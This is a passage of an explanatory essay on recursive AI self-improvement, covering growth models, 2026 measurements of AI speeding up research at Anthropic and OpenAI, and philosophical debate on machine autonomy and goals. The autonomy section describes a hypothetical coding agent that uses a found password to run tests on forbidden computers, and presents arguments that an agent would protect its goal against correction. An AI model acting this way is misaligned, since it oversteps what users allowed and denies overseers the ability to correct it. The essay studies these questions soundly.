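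In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. The generation times now add up to just over 100 years, while the additions to capability have no finite total, so capability does reach infinity in that time. But after nine and a half years, more than 12,000 generations have raised it by only 10.

For almost all of that century, the process without a singularity is far ahead. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much would change within a few years, which is what matters for keeping control.

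### Why faster-than-exponential growth need not end in a singularity

In the equation with a fixed exponent, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord points out that this result depends on the choice of equation. If the rate of improvement is A × log A, for example, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

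Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity is rare among continuous equations. It is the normal result when improvement comes in steps, because it requires only that gains grow faster than capability and that the time per generation cannot shrink to zero. Ord thinks the second condition is very likely to hold. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. He therefore treats this kind of growth as the default.

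Suppose that the first generation takes a year, that each later one takes 10 percent less time, and that each is 10 percent more capable than the last. If generation times can keep shrinking without limit, they add up to ten years and a singularity follows. If no generation can take less than a week, the acceleration ends during the tenth year. Growth is then only exponential, at about 140-fold a year, compared with 10 percent in the first year. Ord expects a path of roughly this shape, followed by a levelling off when algorithms, chips or training data reach their limits.

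A fixed delay has the same effect in a continuous model. Li and colleagues prove that if improvements take any fixed time to reach the AI workforce, their equation has no singularity, whatever the value of r. In their numerical example, growth that starts at about one doubling every 4.5 months reaches infinity within 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof does not cover systems in which some gains feed back instantly.

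A laboratory would find it hard to tell which curve it was on. Capability growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after could look like the start of a singularity, but the growth rate could keep rising this way forever without one. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random moments. If each improvement doubles capability, the singularity comes after 19 months on average, and between about 10 and 32 months in nine cases out of ten.

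Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent chance of error. With improvements of that size, the observer needs to see nine of them, which takes 17 months on average and leaves fewer than two. If improvements are only 1 percent each, the observer can tell after about 6.6 months, with ten months left. Real observers would need longer because, unlike the observer in the model, they would not know the starting pace or the size of the acceleration in advance.

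### What the equations leave out

The simple equation holds λ, β and the stock of chips constant. Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs, which can last three months or more. Jones's equation includes only diminishing returns, as β, and adding generation time accounts for slow processes.

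Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for the others by replacing fixed exponents with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent. They add up the effects that a gain in software efficiency has on further gains, including those that come through the rising difficulty of ideas and the help of more capable AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. In Jones's model with AI researchers the total is p, but in general it can change as research proceeds.

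That makes temporary "growth spurts" likely, because once AI has sped up the parts of research it does well, bottlenecks like those described in the previous section limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, for instance because a program's speed is easier to test than the quality of a business decision.

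The simple equation leaves out some factors that would make self-improvement faster. More capable AI earns more money, which a company can spend on chips and data, raising C as well as A. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software.

The largest gap concerns A, which in the AI version of Jones's model measures how efficiently software does research. The model therefore describes a growing number of researchers of fixed ability, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He thinks this may be a lower bound on what could happen, since laboratories would also make the systems more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled that increase in intelligence properly.

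As with progress in chess, whether AI seems to be improving faster than exponentially depends on the scale, because the logarithm of a quantity may grow much more slowly than the quantity itself. A singularity would still appear on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. But some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that gets 90 percent of tasks right fails once in ten tasks, and one that gets 99 percent right fails once in a hundred. At 100 percent, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks.

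Ord thinks this applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test, but it would not show that the system could learn as efficiently as a person or do other kinds of work.

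### A threshold that systems can cross in both directions

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a more local question: does one small improvement lead to a larger or a smaller one on the next trip around the loop? Epidemiologists ask something similar when they estimate how many people each patient infects. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is χ × a ÷ σ. Here a is how much a gain in AI capability would raise research productivity if the laboratory could use all of it, χ is the fraction that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. (He uses the letter r for yet another quantity, the baseline productivity of research.)

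Suppose an improvement could make research 3 percent more productive, but only half of this benefit survives and further progress becomes 2 percent harder. The reproduction number is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, so the effect shrinks with each cycle. If better testing preserved 90 percent of the benefit, the number would be 1.35 and the effect would grow.

This threshold is the familiar one in a different form. If capability is the logarithm of software efficiency and Jones's model holds, χ × a equals λ and σ equals β, so the reproduction number is r. But Burtsev does not expect this number to stay constant. As a research approach nears its limits, σ rises and the number falls below 1 again, until a new approach makes further progress possible.

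A temporary crossing can still matter a great deal. Burtsev simulated the time it takes to get from a capability level he marked as human-level AI to a higher one he marked as superintelligence. It took 72 years with no feedback, 53 years with weak feedback that never pushed the reproduction number above 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. He chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, so these figures are not forecasts.

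The model also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. Extra staff and chips speed up research, but in the basic version they do not change the reproduction number. A laboratory could therefore advance quickly while below the threshold, or cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. The length of the cycle limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an improvement's effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research effort is added.

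Laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and that each also gains 0.4 from every unit of improvement at the other. An improvement of size 1 at both then produces a further improvement of 1.1 at each, so their gains grow with each round. Burtsev proves the general version for any number of laboratories. A regulator who examined each company separately could therefore miss the crossing.

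## Measurements of AI speeding up its own development

Burtsev's threshold and the ratio r both depend on how much a better AI system speeds up research on its successor. Only the companies that build the most capable systems can observe this speedup directly. In 2026 some of them published figures, and one let outsiders examine its records.

### The share of the work that AI does

Most of the figures concern Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025, and over 80 percent by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google have been vaguer. OpenAI says its staff use AI in nearly every part of the company,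 and Google says AI plays some role in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas.

Research involves much more than writing code, so the 80 percent figure probably overstates AI's contribution. The 26 percent figure is closer to what the equations require, because a system that works with little supervision can run in many copies without a matching number of people. But Anthropic decides what counts as high-level supervision, and outsiders cannot repeat the count.

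The volume of code is also hard to interpret. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. A researcher who used to write one script for an experiment may now ask for eight, most of them minor variations. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times the code still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled output per researcher. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. In one of the small studies in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automated tests, which is a reason to doubt his assumption.

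Staff give much higher estimates. Engineers at Anthropic estimated the benefit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, at about fourfold. By October, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

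According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the fourfold claim implies that Anthropic would be equally well off if it gave up all its AI assistance in return for staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a benefit of that size as very unlikely.

Experiments are a better check than opinions, but they have become hard to run. An earlier METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down, and that developers' own estimates of their speed could be badly wrong. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial, with ten developers from that study and 47 new ones. For the new developers the tools made a difference of about 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. METR still thinks the AI of late 2025 probably sped developers up, because the people and tasks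 missing from the trial may be the ones that gain most.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR later made a fuller measurement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw data on training, computing power and models that the company had not released. METR also interviewed about 15 staff, and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

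The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

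The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models matter, because an estimate published before they were included was about 1.7. He also recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. AI contributed mainly by assisting human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

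The industry had sped up once before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90 percent faster after April 2024, around when companies began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method can therefore produce a jump as large as Anthropic's. A doubled pace also does not show that the process is self-reinforcing, since a one-time gain from a new tool would look the same for a while.

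METR also noted that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later figure look better by comparison. However, the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

Readers cannot examine most of the evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential material, removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster".

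That may be right, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and Anthropic's own reports have not been a good substitute. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it.

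### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is another measure, and it does not depend on a choice of test questions. Developers first train a modern AI model to predict the next fragment in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and zero would mean perfect prediction.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has fallen below 0.8 for recent models. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to settle open mathematical questions that OpenAI's researchers had long thought about. The post suggests that a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

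The loss of OpenAI's models falls steeply in 2026, but the post acknowledges that loss is a limited measure. Companies test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. The lowest loss a model could reach is also unknown, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models near that floor, smaller drops in loss will represent larger gains in ability.

The acceleration also looks sharper because earlier progress on this measure was slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the same newsletter (thezvi), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they are nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which the loss does not measure. So OpenAI's overall progress cannot have sped up by as much as its pretraining did. Toby Ord suspects that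 the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments, which can shift the loss without any change in ability.

OpenAI attributes most of the fall in loss to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR explains the speed-up at Anthropic differently, but the two explanations need not conflict, since they concern different companies and measures. A steep curve in 2026 is still weak evidence of recursive self-improvement until someone has separated these causes.

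### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the speed-up is large enough to keep itself going when people and chips stay fixed. They follow one trip around the loop:

1. More research effort improves software. Software efficiency has roughly tripled every year while research inputs also tripled, so they assume that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency.
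2. Better software makes models more capable. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. More capable models add research effort. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points have to roughly double the effort, which works out at about 15 percent per point.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

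Nobody has measured that gain directly, so this rough estimate relies on staff surveys. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, there was no firm evidence that such tools helped engineers at all. Engineers have since reported the fourfold benefit described above, which is equivalent to a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15 percent per point would have compounded to more than ninefold.

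The true figure may well be below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and research also requires chips, which faster engineers do not add. But 9 percent is an average, and they expect the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. On these numbers, AI development was not sustaining its own acceleration in 2026, but the calculation does not rule that out for the near future.

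Their first step amounts to assuming that r, the returns to research effort, equals 1. Chan and colleagues report higher central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained from historical data on three subfields of AI research. An r of 1.2 lowers the threshold to about 13 percent per point, and an r of 1.9 lowers it to about 8 percent, which is less than the 9 percent from the surveys. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on the choice of r as well as on the survey. But r could also be lower than these estimates. By July 2026 OpenAI had increased the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding AI a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than it used to, the same progress in software implies a lower r.

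Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI took over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They also estimate that if AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

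### Whether chips would hold it back

About 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest went to the final training of models that the company released. A larger workforce of AI researchers would want to run more experiments, but each researcher would get a smaller share of the computing power unless the company bought more chips.

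How serious this is depends on how large experiments have to be. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. A small experiment may give little idea of what works in a model a thousand times larger. But researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and AI systems might improve the extrapolation. One study used changes in the relative prices of labour and chips to estimate how well one can replace the other, but it reached no clear answer.

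Pretraining methods have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models, but only about 1.5 times a year for small ones. The best new methods may help only in larger runs, in which case better software would bring little progress once the supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may also have looked for such methods because they expected to have more chips every year. If so, a company short of chips would look for different improvements.

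METR found no sign at Anthropic that chips, data or a lack of new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress, according to Chan and colleagues. But models can generate their own practice material in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In biology, they may have to wait for laboratory results.

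### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for themselves or governments.

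Opinion divided largely by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. Neither group is a neutral judge. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, but their firms have to impress investors, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those firms.

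The interviews cannot show what the whole field thinks, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and some of those came through personal recommendations. The reasons people gave are more useful. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for machines. Two of them thought AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

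In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, so the difference between them does not show that opinions changed.

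### Machines against human experts

In recent tests, AI systems generally beat human experts who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster. The systems have more trouble finding out why a complex piece of research has gone wrong. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choosing the next step in a project, which takes more judgement. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems have predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. AI systems working on their own have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. In an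 early demonstration, an automated system produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

The evidence on AI's original research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both AI's choice of research and its execution.

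A doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave a reason to expect that judging research ideas will stay hard. Most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable exceptions.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an AI agent gives better value than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first use, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent cost them about $2,500. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on an already fast version. Most achieved little or nothing. The best two were GPT-5.5, which gained about 1 percent,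 and Claude Opus 4.8, which gained about 1.5 percent. The result dates from July 2026 and newer models may do better, but it suggests that AI can more easily outperform one person on a day's work than improve something many people have already refined.

### What this means for the sceptics

Some sceptical expectations about AI now look mistaken. The student who argued that models learn what is typical also doubted that the language models of 2025 could have groundbreaking ideas, but within a year models were settling open problems in mathematics. Greenblatt takes an intelligence explosion seriously, yet his modest forecast for 2026 also looks too low.

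Other objections concern how far to extrapolate the measured trends. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus noted in May 2026 that METR's best-known time-horizon graph covers only software and counts a task as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. At 80 percent success, the tasks are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares such graphs with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts had predicted. Naam agrees that the systems are impressive but objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, a concern METR shares about its own index.

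An analysis by Epoch AI supports part of this. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined at about the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which uses unusual programming problems. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, conditions that companies had not focused on in training.

Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis are harder to test, because they concern growth over many generations of machines. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent per point is consistent with his view that diminishing returns could outweigh AI's help, but a higher r would reverse that result. The doubling at Anthropic, if it is real, is evidence against the view that bottlenecks would prevent even a modest speed-up. But it covers one year at one company, and a thousandfold increase in capability would need about ten doublings.

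## What it means for a machine to be autonomous

The measurements of 2026 show how capable AI systems are becoming, but not how autonomous they are. People mean several things by "autonomous". Engineers usually mean that a machine can run for a long time without an operator. Public unease has a different source, and Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, finds it most vivid in the vision of a superintelligence that generates its own goals and comes into conflict with ours.

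### Five senses of the word

A machine can be autonomous in at least five ways:

- It works unattended, which is operational autonomy.
- It behaves in ways its makers did not fix, because it learns while in use.
- It chooses its own means to an end that people set.
- It chooses its own ends, which is goal autonomy.
- It governs itself by reasons. In Kant's sense, an autonomous being sets its own law, acting on principles that it accepts because it sees good reason for them.

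A machine can be autonomous in one sense but not in another, as four examples show. The first is a thermostat, and the second is an office lift that learns where passengers will need it. The other two are coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. One works alone for a day within its user's limits, and the other reaches its goal by means the user had forbidden.

| Machine | Works unattended | Changes its own rules in use | Chooses its means | Chooses its ends |
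|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | For years | No | No | No |
| Learning lift | For years | Yes | Within a narrow range | No |
| Coding agent | For a day | Usually not | Widely | Only smaller goals that serve the user's |
| Rule-breaking agent | For a day | Usually not | More widely than the user allowed | Only smaller goals that serve the user's |

The lift example comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which describes lifts that learn by trial and error to cut waiting times. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, such a system would learn to leave idle lifts there, and it would have to change again afterwards. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The system's aim is still to cut waiting times, but learning has made its behaviour unpredictable. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting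 times will eventually become as short as possible overall, but it could not have predicted this wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unfair to hold the manufacturer responsible.

The coding agent has more freedom, because a user who wants a slow program to run faster leaves it to decide which files to rewrite, which tests to run and which approaches to abandon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions and reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is working unattended for longer. In one respect such an agent is less autonomous than the lift, because the model inside it usually stays the same while it works. Its behaviour is hard to predict mainly because it can do a task in so many ways.

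The rule-breaking agent is the hardest to classify because breaking a rule can look like acting on goals of its own. Suppose its user told it to leave other teams' computers alone, but it found a password and ran its tests on them anyway. It was still pursuing the user's goal of a faster program. Even if respect for other people's computers was a second goal the user had set, the agent dropped that goal without adopting one of its own. More likely, its training gave more weight to finishing the job than to following the rule. People can therefore lose control of a machine that has no goals of its own.

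None of the four clearly governs itself by reasons. A coding agent can explain why it should leave other people's computers alone, but it could give the same explanation even if that reason had no influence on its behaviour. A change in an agent's goals would not show that it governs itself by reasons either, because a damaged file could scramble its goals and leave it with new ones it had no reason to hold.

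### Intelligence without autonomy

A machine can be highly autonomous with very little ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice is far more capable and less autonomous.

At the other extreme would be a superintelligence that only answers questions. It would know more medicine and engineering than any expert, but it would do nothing until asked and stop once it had answered. Chalmers thinks such a system, with no goals of its own, might be less dangerous than an autonomous one, at least in the hands of a responsible controller.

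He doubts that this arrangement would last. The best route to high intelligence may produce general abilities, not only skill at answering questions. Sooner or later somebody would also build machines with minds like ours, if only by simulating a brain. He still sees a case for building the limited systems first.

A superintelligence that only answers questions could become part of an agent with a great deal of operational autonomy, without any change to the superintelligence itself. Anyone could write a short program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. A person who followed every answer without being able to judge it would have much the same effect.

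### Whether intelligence would bring its own goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason to doubt that machines would gain goal autonomy just by becoming more intelligent, as children do when they grow up and start to question what their parents want for them. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible.

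The thesis defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be a superb planner whether or not his preference is rational.

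The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

These claims are only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that writers exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by treating the possible as likely. The objection is fair, and Bostrom's own paper leaves room for it by allowing that competent designers might give a machine the goal they intended. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the more careful conclusion that, if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing a very intelligent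 agent that it will not seek power.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more directly against separating intelligence from values, and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This describes animals well, but engineers do not have to build machines that way. Today's AI systems may instead pick up some human values from the human writing they learn from, though a system can learn what people value without valuing it itself.

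### Why an agent might keep the goal it has

Bostrom also argues that most agents would have a reason to protect their final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future, so a change of goal would be a setback by its present standards. This applies only to final goals, because an agent will drop smaller goals whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final ones.

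Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paperclip-making AI that is prompted to consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will normally produce more of them, so it keeps that goal. The same reasoning would count against letting people correct the goal.

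A machine can sometimes further its current goal by replacing it. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maker's code and orders it to make protecting ecosystems its goal instead. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, it will get a mountain of 10^17 paperclips that will be kept safe permanently. The paperclip maker calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

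Bostrom lists less dramatic exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that partners would trust it. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of storage and rarely matters.

These arguments assume an agent with a clear final goal. Their defenders say that people change their ends because evolution left them with a jumble of instincts and social influences instead of such a goal. Today's AI systems may be similar. Engineers train them on data instead of writing down a goal, and Chalmers points out that designers who rely on learning cannot directly control how the system turns out. The ends of such a system might drift for the same reason ours do, even if no one persuades it to change them.

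### Whether reason can choose ends

An older dispute underlies this one. David Hume held that a being could want anything, however rational it was, while Kant held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be moral.

According to Chalmers, if Hume was right, greater intelligence will not correct a machine's values, so the values its makers give it matter a great deal. Even good values might be lost as each machine builds the next. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". People would also have less influence over later machines, which might reject the values of earlier ones as irrational. Chalmers sees gaps in the Kantian argument, since a machine might be intelligent without being rational in Kant's demanding sense. He leans towards Hume's view but is not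 certain.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them. A strong enough desire could still override those beliefs, as an addict's craving can override the belief that stealing is wrong. A machine might also be a brilliant planner without ever acquiring such beliefs.

In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig rejects the view that an agent's final goal is fixed. He accepts that examples of people who change their lives don't settle the question, because defenders of that view can attribute those changes to the disorder of human minds. He mainly argues that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world, which changes as the agent learns.

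This happens partly because the meaning of the goal can become unclear. If a machine used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, it would be unclear whether its bits of bent wire still counted as paperclips. A technical definition would not settle such questions for good, because technical terms rest on scientific theories, which can be replaced. An engineer today would not know how to follow an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Judges have similarly argued for generations about whether to read old constitutions as their authors understood them.

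Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that people justify goals by the values they serve, and so would adopt only goals that it found valid. He concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but cannot hope for a machine that simply obeys us either.

The argument about meaning seems the stronger of the two. It implies that a machine's makers could not rely on the wording of its goal to predict what it would do. It does not show that the machine would choose new ends, since the wording could stay the same throughout. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig by a computer scientist, describes a related gap between a goal in the ordinary sense and the fixed, measurable quantity that programmers often substitute for it. For example, a hospital that wants healthy patients may end up measuring waiting times.

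The argument about validity is circular. A machine could fully understand how people justify their goals and be unmoved, just as an atheist can understand a theology without praying. Totschnig argues that a general AI would revise its goal whichever of the main theories of where values come from is true. But one of those theories is that values come from the agent's own will, and in that case the machine's will might endorse the goal it already had.

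### Whether the case for danger uses two kinds of intelligence

The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity depends on both the claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control and the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that these two claims do not fit together, though they do not deny the orthogonality thesis. They think the first concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can do, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal.

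If both claims are about general intelligence, a machine that exceeded us in almost everything should be able, as people are, to reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the result. Suppose instead that both are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens nobody, because it knows nothing beyond the board. An improved version would become dangerous only if it could consider the wider world and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. But why would a machine that could think of that be unable to think that some things matter more than winning at Go?

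Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This example does not quite support their argument, because the general gives up a smaller goal for the sake of the final one, as Bostrom would expect.

Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could consider any thought that we can, but denies that it would have to agree with it. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, if "killing everyone is bad, other things being equal" means that it leads to fewer wins at Go, a machine that cares only about Go will correctly reject the claim. The machine can agree that killing everyone is "bad" in the sense of "against the Ten Commandments" without changing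 its behavior.

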